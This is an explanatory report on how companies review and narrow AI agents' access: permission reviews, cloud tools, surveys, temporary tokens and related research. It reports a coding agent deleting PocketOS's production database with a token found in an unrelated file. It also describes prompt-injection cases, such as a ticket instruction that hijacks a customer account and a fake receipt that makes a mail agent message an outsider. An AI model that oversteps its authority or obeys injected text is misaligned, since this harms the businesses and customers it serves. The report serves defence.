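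The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal to let outside researchers establish which models and safeguards an incident involved and what caused it. Such investigations would make information about known cases more reliable, but they begin only after someone notices a problem. To estimate how many incidents go unnoticed, a company could search a random sample of its old runs and record the age of each incident it finds. It could also plant harmless violations in live runs and measure how long its staff take to respond.

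## How is an agent's access reviewed?

A company can take weeks to notice that an agent has misused its access, so it is safer not to give the agent access it doesn't need. Cloud providers' tools can do much of a privilege review by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used, but they only have records of past use, so someone who knows the agent's job still has to decide what it needs.

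### One review from start to finish

Suppose the online shop reviews its support agent on 1 October, while the order key still has the permissions left over from the pilot project. The review has eight steps:

1. List every agent, and every credential that each one holds or can reach.
2. Name a person who is responsible for each agent.
3. Work out the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do once all the rules that apply to it are combined.
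4. Compare these with the permissions it used in the past 90 days, according to its call records.
5. Decide whether to keep, narrow or remove each permission.
6. Remove the ones the agent doesn't need.
7. Watch for tasks that fail as a result.
8. Record each decision, with the reason and the name of whoever made it.

The support agent turns out to hold 40 permissions, of which it used 9.

| System | Held | Used in 90 days | Removed | Kept for January |
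|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | 18 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Helpdesk | 14 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Payment company | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Model supplier | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 27 | 4 |

The nine permissions the agent used cover ordinary ticket work, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. The 31 unused ones include reading every customer's record and deleting orders. But the agent needs four of the 31 every January, when it extends the return deadline for Christmas presents. It uses them to list December's orders, read their deadlines, change those deadlines and message the customers.

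The shop therefore removes 27 permissions and keeps four. For each of the four, it records the January task as the reason, the head of support as the approver, and 31 January as the expiry date. Without that date, the exceptions could remain in place for years after the Christmas offer ends.

Before removing any permissions, the shop should save the old settings so that it can restore a permission within minutes. In the following weeks, refused requests in the systems' logs will show most of the permissions it removed by mistake. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, so the shop should also check for unfamiliar tools and credentials. Some rare tasks won't come up for months, but running the agent on invented tickets can reveal sooner whether it lacks a permission they need.

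The review needs someone who understands the agent's purpose and someone who understands the technical permissions. Microsoft separates these roles in Entra, its identity service. A technical owner manages an agent's setup and credentials, while a sponsor from the business side is accountable for its purpose and its access reviews. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the role passes to the sponsor's manager if the sponsor leaves. At the shop, the head of support knows whether the agent should ever delete an order, and a developer knows that a permission called "orders.write" would let it.

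### The token behind the PocketOS deletion

Many companies would struggle with the first step, listing their agents and credentials. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Okta sells identity management and benefits from that result, but such a list is hard to complete even at a small company.

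A coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete the production database at Railway, his hosting company.

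Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane says tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company offered tokens for a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token for the whole account.

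They may both be partly right. A token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the production database. Abdelwahab describes project and workspace tokens, which limit where a token works, but he doesn't mention a way to limit a token to managing domains. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, a production token might still have been able to delete the service's data.

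On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed newer bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The backups had looked unavailable to Crane, but Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies elsewhere. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard.

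Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of safety rules it had broken. The model wrote it afterwards at his request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. His conclusion from the rules themselves is sounder. He argues that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the token system has to enforce limits.

A review of the credentials that PocketOS had given its agent would have missed this token, because nobody had given it to the agent. The list of credentials to review has to include every one in the files an agent can read, and a secret scanner can produce most of that list. Comparing granted with used permissions could then have shown that a token used only for domains could also delete a database.

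### Adding up what an agent can do

An agent also gets permissions from the people and programs it works with. The assistant on Lena's laptop can do everything her helpdesk login allows. If the support agent can send order changes to a warehouse agent that doesn't check who sent them, the support agent can in effect change orders itself. The shop won't find that permission by reviewing the support agent's keys.

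Other rules take permissions away. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes effective permissions as the intersection of all the policies that apply. If an agent's role allows {read, delete} and a company-wide policy allows {read, write}, then

{read, delete} ∩ {read, write} = {read}

so the agent can only read. A policy attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, can also give an agent access, so a reviewer who checks only the agent's own role may get the wrong answer.

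Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the support agent is allowed to change a customer's email address and send a password reset link, both of which are routine requests. An instruction hidden in a ticket could get the agent to change another customer's address to the attacker's and send the reset link there, giving the attacker control of the account.

Cloud services have similar combinations of permissions. In AWS, the iam:PassRole permission lets an identity assign a role to a cloud service. If an agent has this permission for an administrator's role and can also create small programs that run in the cloud, it can write a program that does what the agent itself isn't allowed to do. AWS doesn't track iam:PassRole in its last accessed information, so a reviewer can't tell from that record whether the agent ever uses the permission.

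In Google Cloud, one service account may have permission to act as another. Google's *Overview of role recommendations* warns that an identity can move from project to project this way and gain permissions at each step. Google's tool reports such links between projects but rates them all as low severity. It doesn't recommend removing access based on these links alone, because a working program may depend on them.

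With 40 permissions, the shop would have 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of permissions to consider, but with the 13 that remain after the review, it has 78. Removing unused permissions therefore makes dangerous combinations much easier to find, although a few will remain. For example, the support agent needs to look up orders and post replies, and together these permissions let it tell one customer another's address. The shop can't remove either permission, but it can limit order lookups to orders from the customer who opened the ticket.

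### Used and needed permissions

The comparison in step 4 counts recorded actions, some of which may not be part of the agent's job. Google Cloud counts a permission as used even if a program only checks whether it has that permission. AWS includes refused attempts in its record of when an identity last accessed a service. An agent that tries several ways to reach a goal can therefore make permissions it doesn't need look necessary. If a prompt injection got the support agent to export customer data, the export permission would count as used, just like the refund permission.

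A used permission can also be far too broad. The agent might look up 60 orders a day with a permission that covers all 400,000. In Borah's example, a support agent's token covered the entire customer table, and a search for unused permissions would have missed this because the agent used the table regularly. AWS's last accessed information doesn't name the resources an agent touched, a problem a user raised on AWS's support forum in *How to identify resources an IAM role has access to*. The reviewer therefore needs detailed call records to find out which orders or files the agent opened.

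The opposite mistake is to treat an unused permission as unnecessary. The January task falls outside the 90 days, and so would a task that the agent does only when a supplier goes bankrupt. Google tries to predict future needs with a machine-learning model. If other users who needed permissions A and B often needed C, the model predicts that someone who uses A and B may need C. The model probably works better for common jobs than for an agent with an unusual one, and it can't replace the sponsor's knowledge that the shop extends return deadlines every January.

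### What AWS, Google and Microsoft check

The three large cloud providers automate different parts of the review. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* lists unused roles, access keys, passwords and permissions. Google's tool suggests removing a role or replacing it with one that grants fewer permissions. Microsoft's Entra focuses more on approval and expiry. It bundles permissions into "access packages" that administrators can assign to agents for a limited time, with one or more people approving each request.

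| Tool | Period | How the access ends | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | 90 days by default, adjustable | A person removes it | Which data operations the agent uses |
| Google Cloud role recommendations | At most 90 days | A person accepts the recommendation | Permissions granted under a condition |
| Microsoft Entra | Set for each access package | It expires, or a reviewer refuses to renew it | Unused permissions inside a package that the agent still needs |

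AWS's record of individual actions covers management operations, such as creating or deleting a storage folder, but not operations on data, such as reading or deleting a file in that folder. This gap matters because agents spend most of their time working with data. If an agent reads files every day and has never deleted one, a reviewer can tell from the record that it uses the storage service, but not that it doesn't need the delete permission.

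The last accessed record also doesn't account for session policies, which are extra limits on a temporary credential, or for policies attached to resources. If the shop limited each agent run with a session policy, the record would list access that the agent doesn't have. AWS offers a separate analysis that combines several kinds of policy, but the shop would first have to choose which resources to check.

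Google's tool skips any role granted under a condition, and in Google Cloud an expiry date counts as a condition. If the shop followed good practice and gave the January permissions an end date, the tool would stop analysing them. It also skips access lists on individual resources and the separate permission system of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software. After someone grants a role, the first analysis can take ten days to appear and the first recommendation, by default, 90 days, so an agent that exists for only a month would be gone before the recommendation arrived.

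Microsoft also has a policy for idle agents, in preview. It notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* on Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. A separate agent that worked only in January would be disabled each spring but not deleted before the following January. The policy doesn't remove unused permissions from an active agent, even if it has 31 of them.

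Lookback periods differ within AWS too. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a version of unused access analysis that runs every 24 hours and always covers the previous 90 days. AWS also keeps at least 400 days of information on when an identity last used each service, so a reviewer who suspects that access is needed for a yearly task can check further back.

None of these tools alone would be enough to review the support agent's access. The agent's permissions are in a helpdesk, a payment company's system and the shop's own order system, which a cloud provider's usage analysis doesn't normally cover. The shop would have to list the permissions itself and match them to its call records.

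### The 96% figure

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint project with the data security company Cyera, is the most prominent measurement of unused access. It covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and found that workers left 96% of the permissions unused over 90 days. Oso sells software that controls permissions, and both companies use the result to promote their products.

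The figure is about people, and Oso didn't measure any agents. Oso argues that agents will inherit the unused permissions and use them. It labels its claim that an agent could read all the available records within seconds as an illustration. Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that had already bought tools to manage access or data risk. Other companies could have even more surplus access.

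Oso's headline figure, that 4% of permissions were used, is hard to reconcile with the report's other figures. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything in the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, the share in use would be 4% × 17%, or about 0.7%. To reach 4%, the active workers would have to hold nearly a quarter of all permissions. That's possible if a few popular applications account for many of the permissions, but Oso doesn't explain the calculation.

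The 17% figure for active workers is the more useful comparison for an agent. Much of the 96% comes from people who never opened an application, whereas a company normally connects an agent to an application so that the agent will use it. The active workers left 83% of their permissions unused, close to the support agent's 78% (31 of 40). Even the 17% may include access that is much too broad, because using a permission once counts as full use.

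Oso and Cyera both draw conclusions that the data don't support. Oso found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive records they could reach, and concludes that they have ten times the access they need. But a nurse may need access to every patient's file on her ward even if she opens only a few. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) claims that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", but if the shop did this, its customers would notice in January.

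### Least privilege and incident rates

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access software, published *The 2026 State of AI in Enterprise Infrastructure Security* in February. It reports that 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access had reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave only the access needed. Articles about AI agents often claim from these figures that least privilege cuts security incidents from 76% to 17%, and many headlines use the ratio, "4.5 times".

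The market research company Eleven conducted the survey in December 2025. InfoQ (2026) describes the sample as 205 security chiefs, security architects and platform leaders at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. Respondents could report an "incident" that they only strongly suspected, and the questions covered AI systems in general as well as agents. Nobody checked the respondents' permissions or incident records.

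The published percentages suggest that the least-privilege group was small. Across the whole survey, 59% of organisations reported or suspected an incident. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, about 71% had too much access and 29% had least privilege, given their incident rates of 76% and 17% (0.71 × 76% + 0.29 × 17% ≈ 59%). The 17% would then represent roughly 10 of 60 organisations. The true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 29%, still far below 76%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

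The 71% is also close to the 70% of respondents in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* who said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If Teleport sorted organisations by this answer, "too much access" means more than a person would get, which isn't necessarily more than the task requires.

Even a large difference in incident rates between organisations with broad and narrow agent access wouldn't show that reviewing permissions prevents incidents. An organisation that uses AI heavily may give it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. After an incident, investigators may look closely at an agent's permissions for the first time and find that they were too broad. An organisation with poor monitoring might wrongly believe that its agents have narrow access and that it has had no incidents.

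Teleport calls excess access the most predictive factor it found, but this correlation doesn't show that excess access causes incidents. Its survey also found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident about their use of AI, compared with 33% among the others. The confident organisations may have more incidents simply because they use more AI, and the same may be true of those with broad permissions.

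Removing a permission still very likely prevents some incidents, because an agent can't delete a database with a token that doesn't allow it. The survey can't show how many incidents this prevents. A company with hundreds of agents could find out more by reviewing a random half of them first and comparing the number of harmful actions in the two halves. It should count the actions the same way for both, since a reviewed agent may also get more attention afterwards.

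In a second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said that their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. An agent can usually exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are broader. A review is supposed to find this difference, but the survey does not show what a review would achieve.

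### Approval without scrutiny

A review accomplishes nothing if the reviewer approves every permission without thinking about it. Microsoft says manual reviews go wrong because reviewers don't always have the records they need to decide and often don't have enough time. A manager responsible for 50 agents with 40 permissions each could approve all 2,000 permissions in a minute, but reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take about 11 hours.

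Reviewers also have a reason to approve existing access, because colleagues notice an outage at once, while surplus access may do no harm for years. Developers leave leaked keys in place for the same reason. Sonrai Security, which sells a product for removing unused access, argues in *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* that most teams already know roughly how much of it they have, but hesitate to remove it because doing so might break something.

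People also pay less attention as they make more decisions, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Reviewing permissions is a calmer task, and a reviewer can look things up, but probably no one is as careful with the 1,500th permission as with the first.

Microsoft offered an AI assistant, the Access Review Agent, to help reviewers. It gathered information about each case, recommended a decision and let the reviewer complete the review in a chat. According to Microsoft, it could handle no more than 35 decisions per review and didn't support roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or in Entra itself. It was therefore unsuited to long reviews, in which people are most likely to stop reading, and to some of the most powerful permissions. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft removed the assistant from its list of available Entra agents on 1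 April 2026. Even a better assistant could make the problem worse if reviewers approved its recommendations as automatically as they had approved the permissions.

Asking the sponsor fewer questions seems more promising. The shop could remove unused permissions automatically after giving the sponsor two weeks to object. The sponsor would then explain only the four exceptions and check whether the nine used permissions are too broad, which is 13 decisions instead of 40. Oso recommends starting with permissions to change, delete and export data, since mistakes with these do the most damage. For an agent that reads tickets from strangers, permissions to read private data should also be reviewed early.

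Making access expire by default also helps, because otherwise a reviewer who does nothing leaves everything in place. Under Microsoft's access packages, an agent loses its access on the expiry date unless someone requests an extension and another person approves it. An agent could stop in the middle of a task because its sponsor was on holiday, so the reminders should also go to a second person.

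The reviewer also needs a question they can understand. It is much harder to approve access by habit when the question is "The agent can change or delete any order. It has done neither in 90 days. Which task needs this?" than when it is "orders.write: approve?" The answer to the more detailed question can also go straight into the record.

The shop can test its reviewers by planting permissions that no agent needs, such as access to an empty database, and counting how many they remove. Careful reviewers may still have a high approval rate, because an earlier cleanup may have left only necessary permissions. But if they approve eight of ten planted permissions, the shop should shorten the lists they review before relying on their decisions again.

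## How often should access be reviewed, and can temporary access replace review?

Even a careful reviewer removes surplus access only on the day of the review. A company can review access on fixed dates, review it whenever the agent changes, or grant permissions for one task at a time so that there is little surplus to find. Temporary permissions can replace much of the work of checking permission lists, but someone still has to review the rules that grant them.

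### Reviews on fixed dates

Auditors tend to like fixed review dates because they can easily check whether a review took place. A better reason for fixed dates is that reviews happen even if nobody notices a change. When Barracuda's project with an AI company ended, nobody retired the access key, and the end of a project doesn't set off an alert. A quarterly review of all keys held by outside companies would have had a fair chance of finding the key.

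The weakness is the wait. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random moment and the next review removes it, it stays for half the interval between reviews on average. With 90 days between reviews, that is 45 days on average and 90 at most. Reviewers also miss things. If the interval is T and a reviewer recognises an unneeded permission with probability r, the average wait is

T/2 + T(1 − r)/r

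because the permission survives (1 − r)/r reviews on average before someone removes it. A reviewer who approves eight of ten planted permissions has r = 0.2, which gives 45 + 90 × 4 = 405 days. Even this is optimistic, because it treats every review as a fresh look, and someone who approved a permission in April will probably approve it again in July.

Software can check access every day, but the benefit depends on what it compares.

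| Check | Average time an unneeded permission stays | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review that catches everything | 45 days | 90 days |
| Quarterly review that catches one in five | 405 days | No limit |
| Nightly comparison with a list of approved permissions | Half a day | 1 day |
| Nightly search for permissions unused for 90 days | About 90 days | 91 days |

The nightly comparison finds only added permissions. If the online shop stores the 13 permissions it approved for its support agent in October, the software can report a fourteenth by the next morning, but it can't detect that one of the 13 is no longer necessary. A search for unused permissions can, but only after the permission has gone unused for 90 days. That is about twice the average delay of a quarterly review by someone who knows the agent's job well enough to judge without usage records. A reviewer who relies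 on the same 90 days of records would need 135 days on average. Searching only the last 30 days would be faster, but it would also flag permissions for every task that the agent does once a quarter.

### Reviews after a change

Access usually becomes wrong because something has changed, which is a reason to review it when the change happens. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a way to automate this. Programs subscribe to security signals, such as a revoked session or a higher risk level. When a signal arrives, the program should end sessions, reduce privileges or re-evaluate the access policy before letting the agent continue.

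Other events call for a person.

| Event | What the shop should check |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | Whether the tool is dangerous in combination with existing permissions |
| A new model or prompt goes live | Whether the agent still uses the same permissions on a set of invented tickets |
| The agent gets a new owner | Whether the new owner can explain each exception |
| A task begins or ends | Which permissions exist only for that task |
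| A monitor raises a real alert | Which permissions made the harm possible |
| An agent or key is idle for 60 days | Whether anyone still needs it |

If the shop updates its agent every two weeks, it will have at least 26 events a year that call for a review. Reviewers who had to check every permission each time would soon start approving them without scrutiny, so each review should cover only what the event could have affected.

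This approach fails when nobody reports the event. A developer may add a tool without telling anyone, or customers may gradually stop making the kind of request that a permission was for. The idle trigger wouldn't catch the second case, because the agent is still active every day.

### Permissions for one task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents should have no standing access. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege in 1975, but companies settled for role-based permissions because they couldn't set up each employee's access again for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the necessary permissions when assigning the task. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, no matter how capable it is or what an attacker persuades it to do.

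*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool visible to the model as standing authority, and argues that an agent should get high-risk tools only when the task requires them and someone has authorised their use.

The first argument is weaker at the shop because the support agent's task arrives as a ticket, which an attacker may have written to obtain more permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. The shop should therefore take the limits from its own policy and records, and use the ticket only to identify the order.

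### One refund, from request to expiry

Just-in-time access for the broken kettle would work like this:

1. **Request.** The agent's program asks the shop's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, for permission to refund order 5512. It includes the ticket number and proves its own identity with a short-lived credential.
2. **Policy decision.** The server checks that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, that she bought the kettle within the return period, that nobody has refunded it already and that 45 euros isn't more than she paid. If the amount were above 100 euros, the server would ask an employee.
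3. **Token.** The server issues a token that allows one refund of up to 45 euros on order 5512. The token names the agent and the system that may accept it, and it expires after two minutes.
4. **Use.** The program sends the token with its refund request. The receiving system compares the request with the token, makes the payment and records the token's number so that nobody can use it again.
5. **Expiry.** A copy that turns up in a log that evening is worthless.

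In the prompt-injection example, the agent would have to request thirty tokens, and the server would refuse the ones for orders outside the return period. The server would still approve a refund for a recent order whose buyer falsely claims the item arrived broken.

For a busy agent, the token's narrow scope matters more than its short life. If the agent makes 100 refunds a day and each uses a two-minute token, at least one token could be valid for up to 200 minutes of the day. That is plenty of time for an intruder who controls the agent, but each token covers only one order.

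*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a token that expires but has no limit on actions or resources with three stricter versions. One limits the token to certain actions and resources. Another also requires proof that the sender holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. The strictest sends each request to a separate policy engine and refuses the request if no valid decision comes back. The version with the private key passed all eight of its tests, which included a stolen token, a repeated request and an attempt at a forbidden action. These tests show that the checks work as programmed, but not that software can choose the right limits, because the researchers wrote the permissions for each task themselves.

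The payment company probably accepts only an ordinary API key, so the shop would also need something like a proxy to check the narrow token and then add the real key. The proxy would then have standing access to refunds instead of the agent, so the shop would have to protect and review the proxy.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

An agent often starts with more authority than its next step requires. The assistant on Lena's laptop acts for her, and she can read and close any ticket. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, lets the assistant's program trade its current token for one with a specific purpose, such as closing ticket 9101. The new token can name both Lena and the assistant. If the assistant hands part of the work to another agent, it can exchange the token again, and the authorisation server should give the second agent no more authority than its part requires.

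*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists two other OAuth extensions that help here. Resource indicators limit a token to a particular system, so the helpdesk's token wouldn't work at the payment company. Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details, such as an order number and an amount, which an ordinary scope doesn't include.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) mainly criticizes scopes for leaving out these details. A scope normally covers a kind of operation, such as issuing refunds, while the user wants one particular refund. The paper proposes PAuth, a system that uses a language model once to translate the task into a restricted formal language. A fixed procedure then checks each call against that translation. The agent can't get around this check by arguing, but if the translation is too broad, the procedure will allow calls the user didn't intend.

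A system that receives a token may also pass it on to several smaller programs behind it. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds the token in a log or crash report could use it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend transaction tokens, which are tied to one transaction and its details, so a token issued for the 45-euro kettle couldn't be used to pay 450 euros.

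### What the IETF and NIST have produced so far

No finished standard covers all this. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues reached its third revision in July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Internet-Drafts are works in progress that expire after six months. Kasselman and colleagues work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity products, but their proposal mostly combines existing standards that any company can use.

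According to the paper, credentials should be short-lived and must have an expiry date, and static API keys are unsuitable for agents. By that standard, the shop would have to stop using both its order key and its payment key. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough to authorise an action, because the authorisation server must record the approval and issue the permission. The paper acknowledges that existing protocols don't handle approvals in the middle of a task very well.

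But the proposal declares the hardest step, translating a task into the permissions it requires, out of scope. It also excludes the format of the policy used to decide on requests. Two companies could therefore follow the proposal completely, and one could give its support agent a token for a single order while the other gives out tokens for the entire order system.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, came out on 5 February 2026 and is still a draft. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*, the plan is to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference talk on NIST's next steps, reports over 600 formal responses to the paper.

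### Software that works out the permissions

Researchers have built several systems for the step that the IETF proposal leaves out. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task, and blocks any tool call that matches no rule. A rule might allow a refund only if the order is 5512 and the amount is at most 45 euros. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones didn't. If they do, they need approval; otherwise they take effect immediately.

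Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, or slightly fewer with some models. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

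These tests approved every new rule automatically to simulate a careless user, so the low rates don't depend on human attention. No attack succeeded with a careful reviewer, but that result assumes someone with strong security awareness who would, for example, never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. The main results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without protection, and 0.5% with Progent, so a company with a newer model would probably gain fewer percentage points.

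*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions without using a language model to choose them. It takes the agent's plan, looks up which OAuth scopes cover each step and finds the least sensitive combination. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. This adds 1–6% to the running time. On requests that involved several applications, running time rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions. Commercial language models found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%.

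The calculation is only as good as its measure of sensitivity, which counts a scope as more sensitive if it covers more tools, so a scope that allows only deletion could rank below one that allows ten kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope blocked. They acknowledge that it doesn't stop extra calls within an approved scope. Once a user had approved refunds, it would allow all thirty.

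A check of commercial products using MiniScope also found that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than they needed. Claude's Google Drive connector, described as read-only, had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. A review at connection could have caught this before any user approved it.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose the support agent can find the kettle's purchase date by reading either the dates of all orders or this customer's entire file. Either permission is enough, and neither contains the other. Which is smaller depends on whether the shop is more concerned about exposing a little data on everyone or a lot on one person, and the shop has to specify that before software can choose between them.

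Newer systems try to learn which permissions agents need from records of past tasks. *PRISM*, a November 2026 system unrelated to the leak benchmark of the same name, groups these records into a limited number of roles, each with just enough access to finish its tasks. Its evaluation covers 325 tasks and 160 tools. A system that learns from past runs could copy permissions they didn't need, so PRISM tries to determine whether a permission was necessary for the result and not merely present.

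### Does anything remain to review?

Temporary access has to end, which is easy to forget when an agent requests permissions one by one. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the unnecessary permissions an agent could use at each step of a task. For example, a task might have three steps: reading an order, refunding it and posting a reply. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0.

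Over 12 invented workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. Requesting permissions as needed halved the total, but only by removing access granted too early. The agent still held as many permissions it had finished using as when it received them all at the start. In a small test with a mail agent, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The agent sent the message in all nine runs when permissions lasted, and in none of the three when they expired.

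The zero is an idealized result, because Yu and colleagues told the system exactly which permission each step needed. None of their 12 workflows needed the same permission twice, whereas a support agent may have to look up three orders because a customer mistyped a number. The comparison still matters for MiniScope, because its users can choose "always allow". Users who choose it often enough give the agent standing access again without deciding to.

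A more basic objection is that the rules for granting access can become too broad. An intruder who controls the agent can request any token the rules permit, so the agent's real access is everything it could obtain. Suppose the shop adds a rule in January that lets the agent change return deadlines, and nobody removes it. A hidden instruction in a ticket could still exploit that rule in June, even if each token lasts only two minutes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. People make mistakes when they write those rules, and hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's automatic updates to loosen them.

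Temporary access still requires someone to review the rules that grant it, but, as its supporters can point out, rules are much easier to review than permissions because there are fewer of them. Kasselman and colleagues also want companies to keep the rules in a form that people can review and track by version. A coworker can then check each change before it takes effect, as developers do with code. The server's log also shows which rule granted each token, so a rule that has granted nothing since January is easy to spot.

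Temporary access can also have lasting effects. An agent with two minutes of access may create an API key that works for years. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* addresses this by requiring a separate decision when an authorised call returns a new account or resource. Without such a check, the organisation has to keep searching for credentials its agents have created.

The server also can't just grant whatever an agent requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools an agent gets but don't check by default whether each call is authorised. A company that uses one of these frameworks has to add that check itself.

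People can't make all of these decisions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, 500 requests would bring 90 to 300 prompts, and Anthropic found that users approve more than nine in ten such prompts anyway. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its rule changes, which suggests that software can settle most cases and leave the rest to a person. (The two percentages count different things, so they don't show that Progent asks ten times less often.)

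Automatic decisions have their own drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The support agent makes about 24,000 API calls a day, so if the server wrongly refused one in 1,000, customers would face about 24 wrongful refusals a day. The agent would also stop working if the server failed.

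The shop should therefore start by using narrow tokens for refunds, deletions and exports, where they prevent the most damage. The agent can keep its access to open tickets, which it needs all day. The shop should review each rule when someone changes it, compare the agent's permissions with the approved list every night, and review all the rules and the proxy's keys on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. If a fixed review finds surplus access, the shop should identify which event should have revealed it earlier and make that event a trigger for review. If two fixed reviews in a row catch the few unneeded permissions that someone planted as a test and find no others, the shop can probably wait longer before the next one.

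## What do official guidance, standards and law require?

Whether the online shop has to review its agent's access twice a year depends on which rules apply to it. None of the main laws and standards requires every company that runs AI agents to use secret scanning, API call monitoring and privilege review. Binding rules cover parts of these practices for companies that handle payment cards, for high-risk AI systems in the EU and for US federal agencies. Voluntary guidance deals with agents more directly.

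In the table, PCI DSS is the card companies' security standard, SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and OWASP is a non-profit group that publishes lists of common security risks. "Five Eyes guidance" refers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

| Text | Whom it binds | Date | Secret scanning | API call monitoring | Privilege review |
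|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Companies that handle card data, by contract | 31 March 2025 for reviews of software accounts | Not required, though it restricts stored passwords | Log reviews required | Required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not covered | Logging and monitoring required | Not covered |
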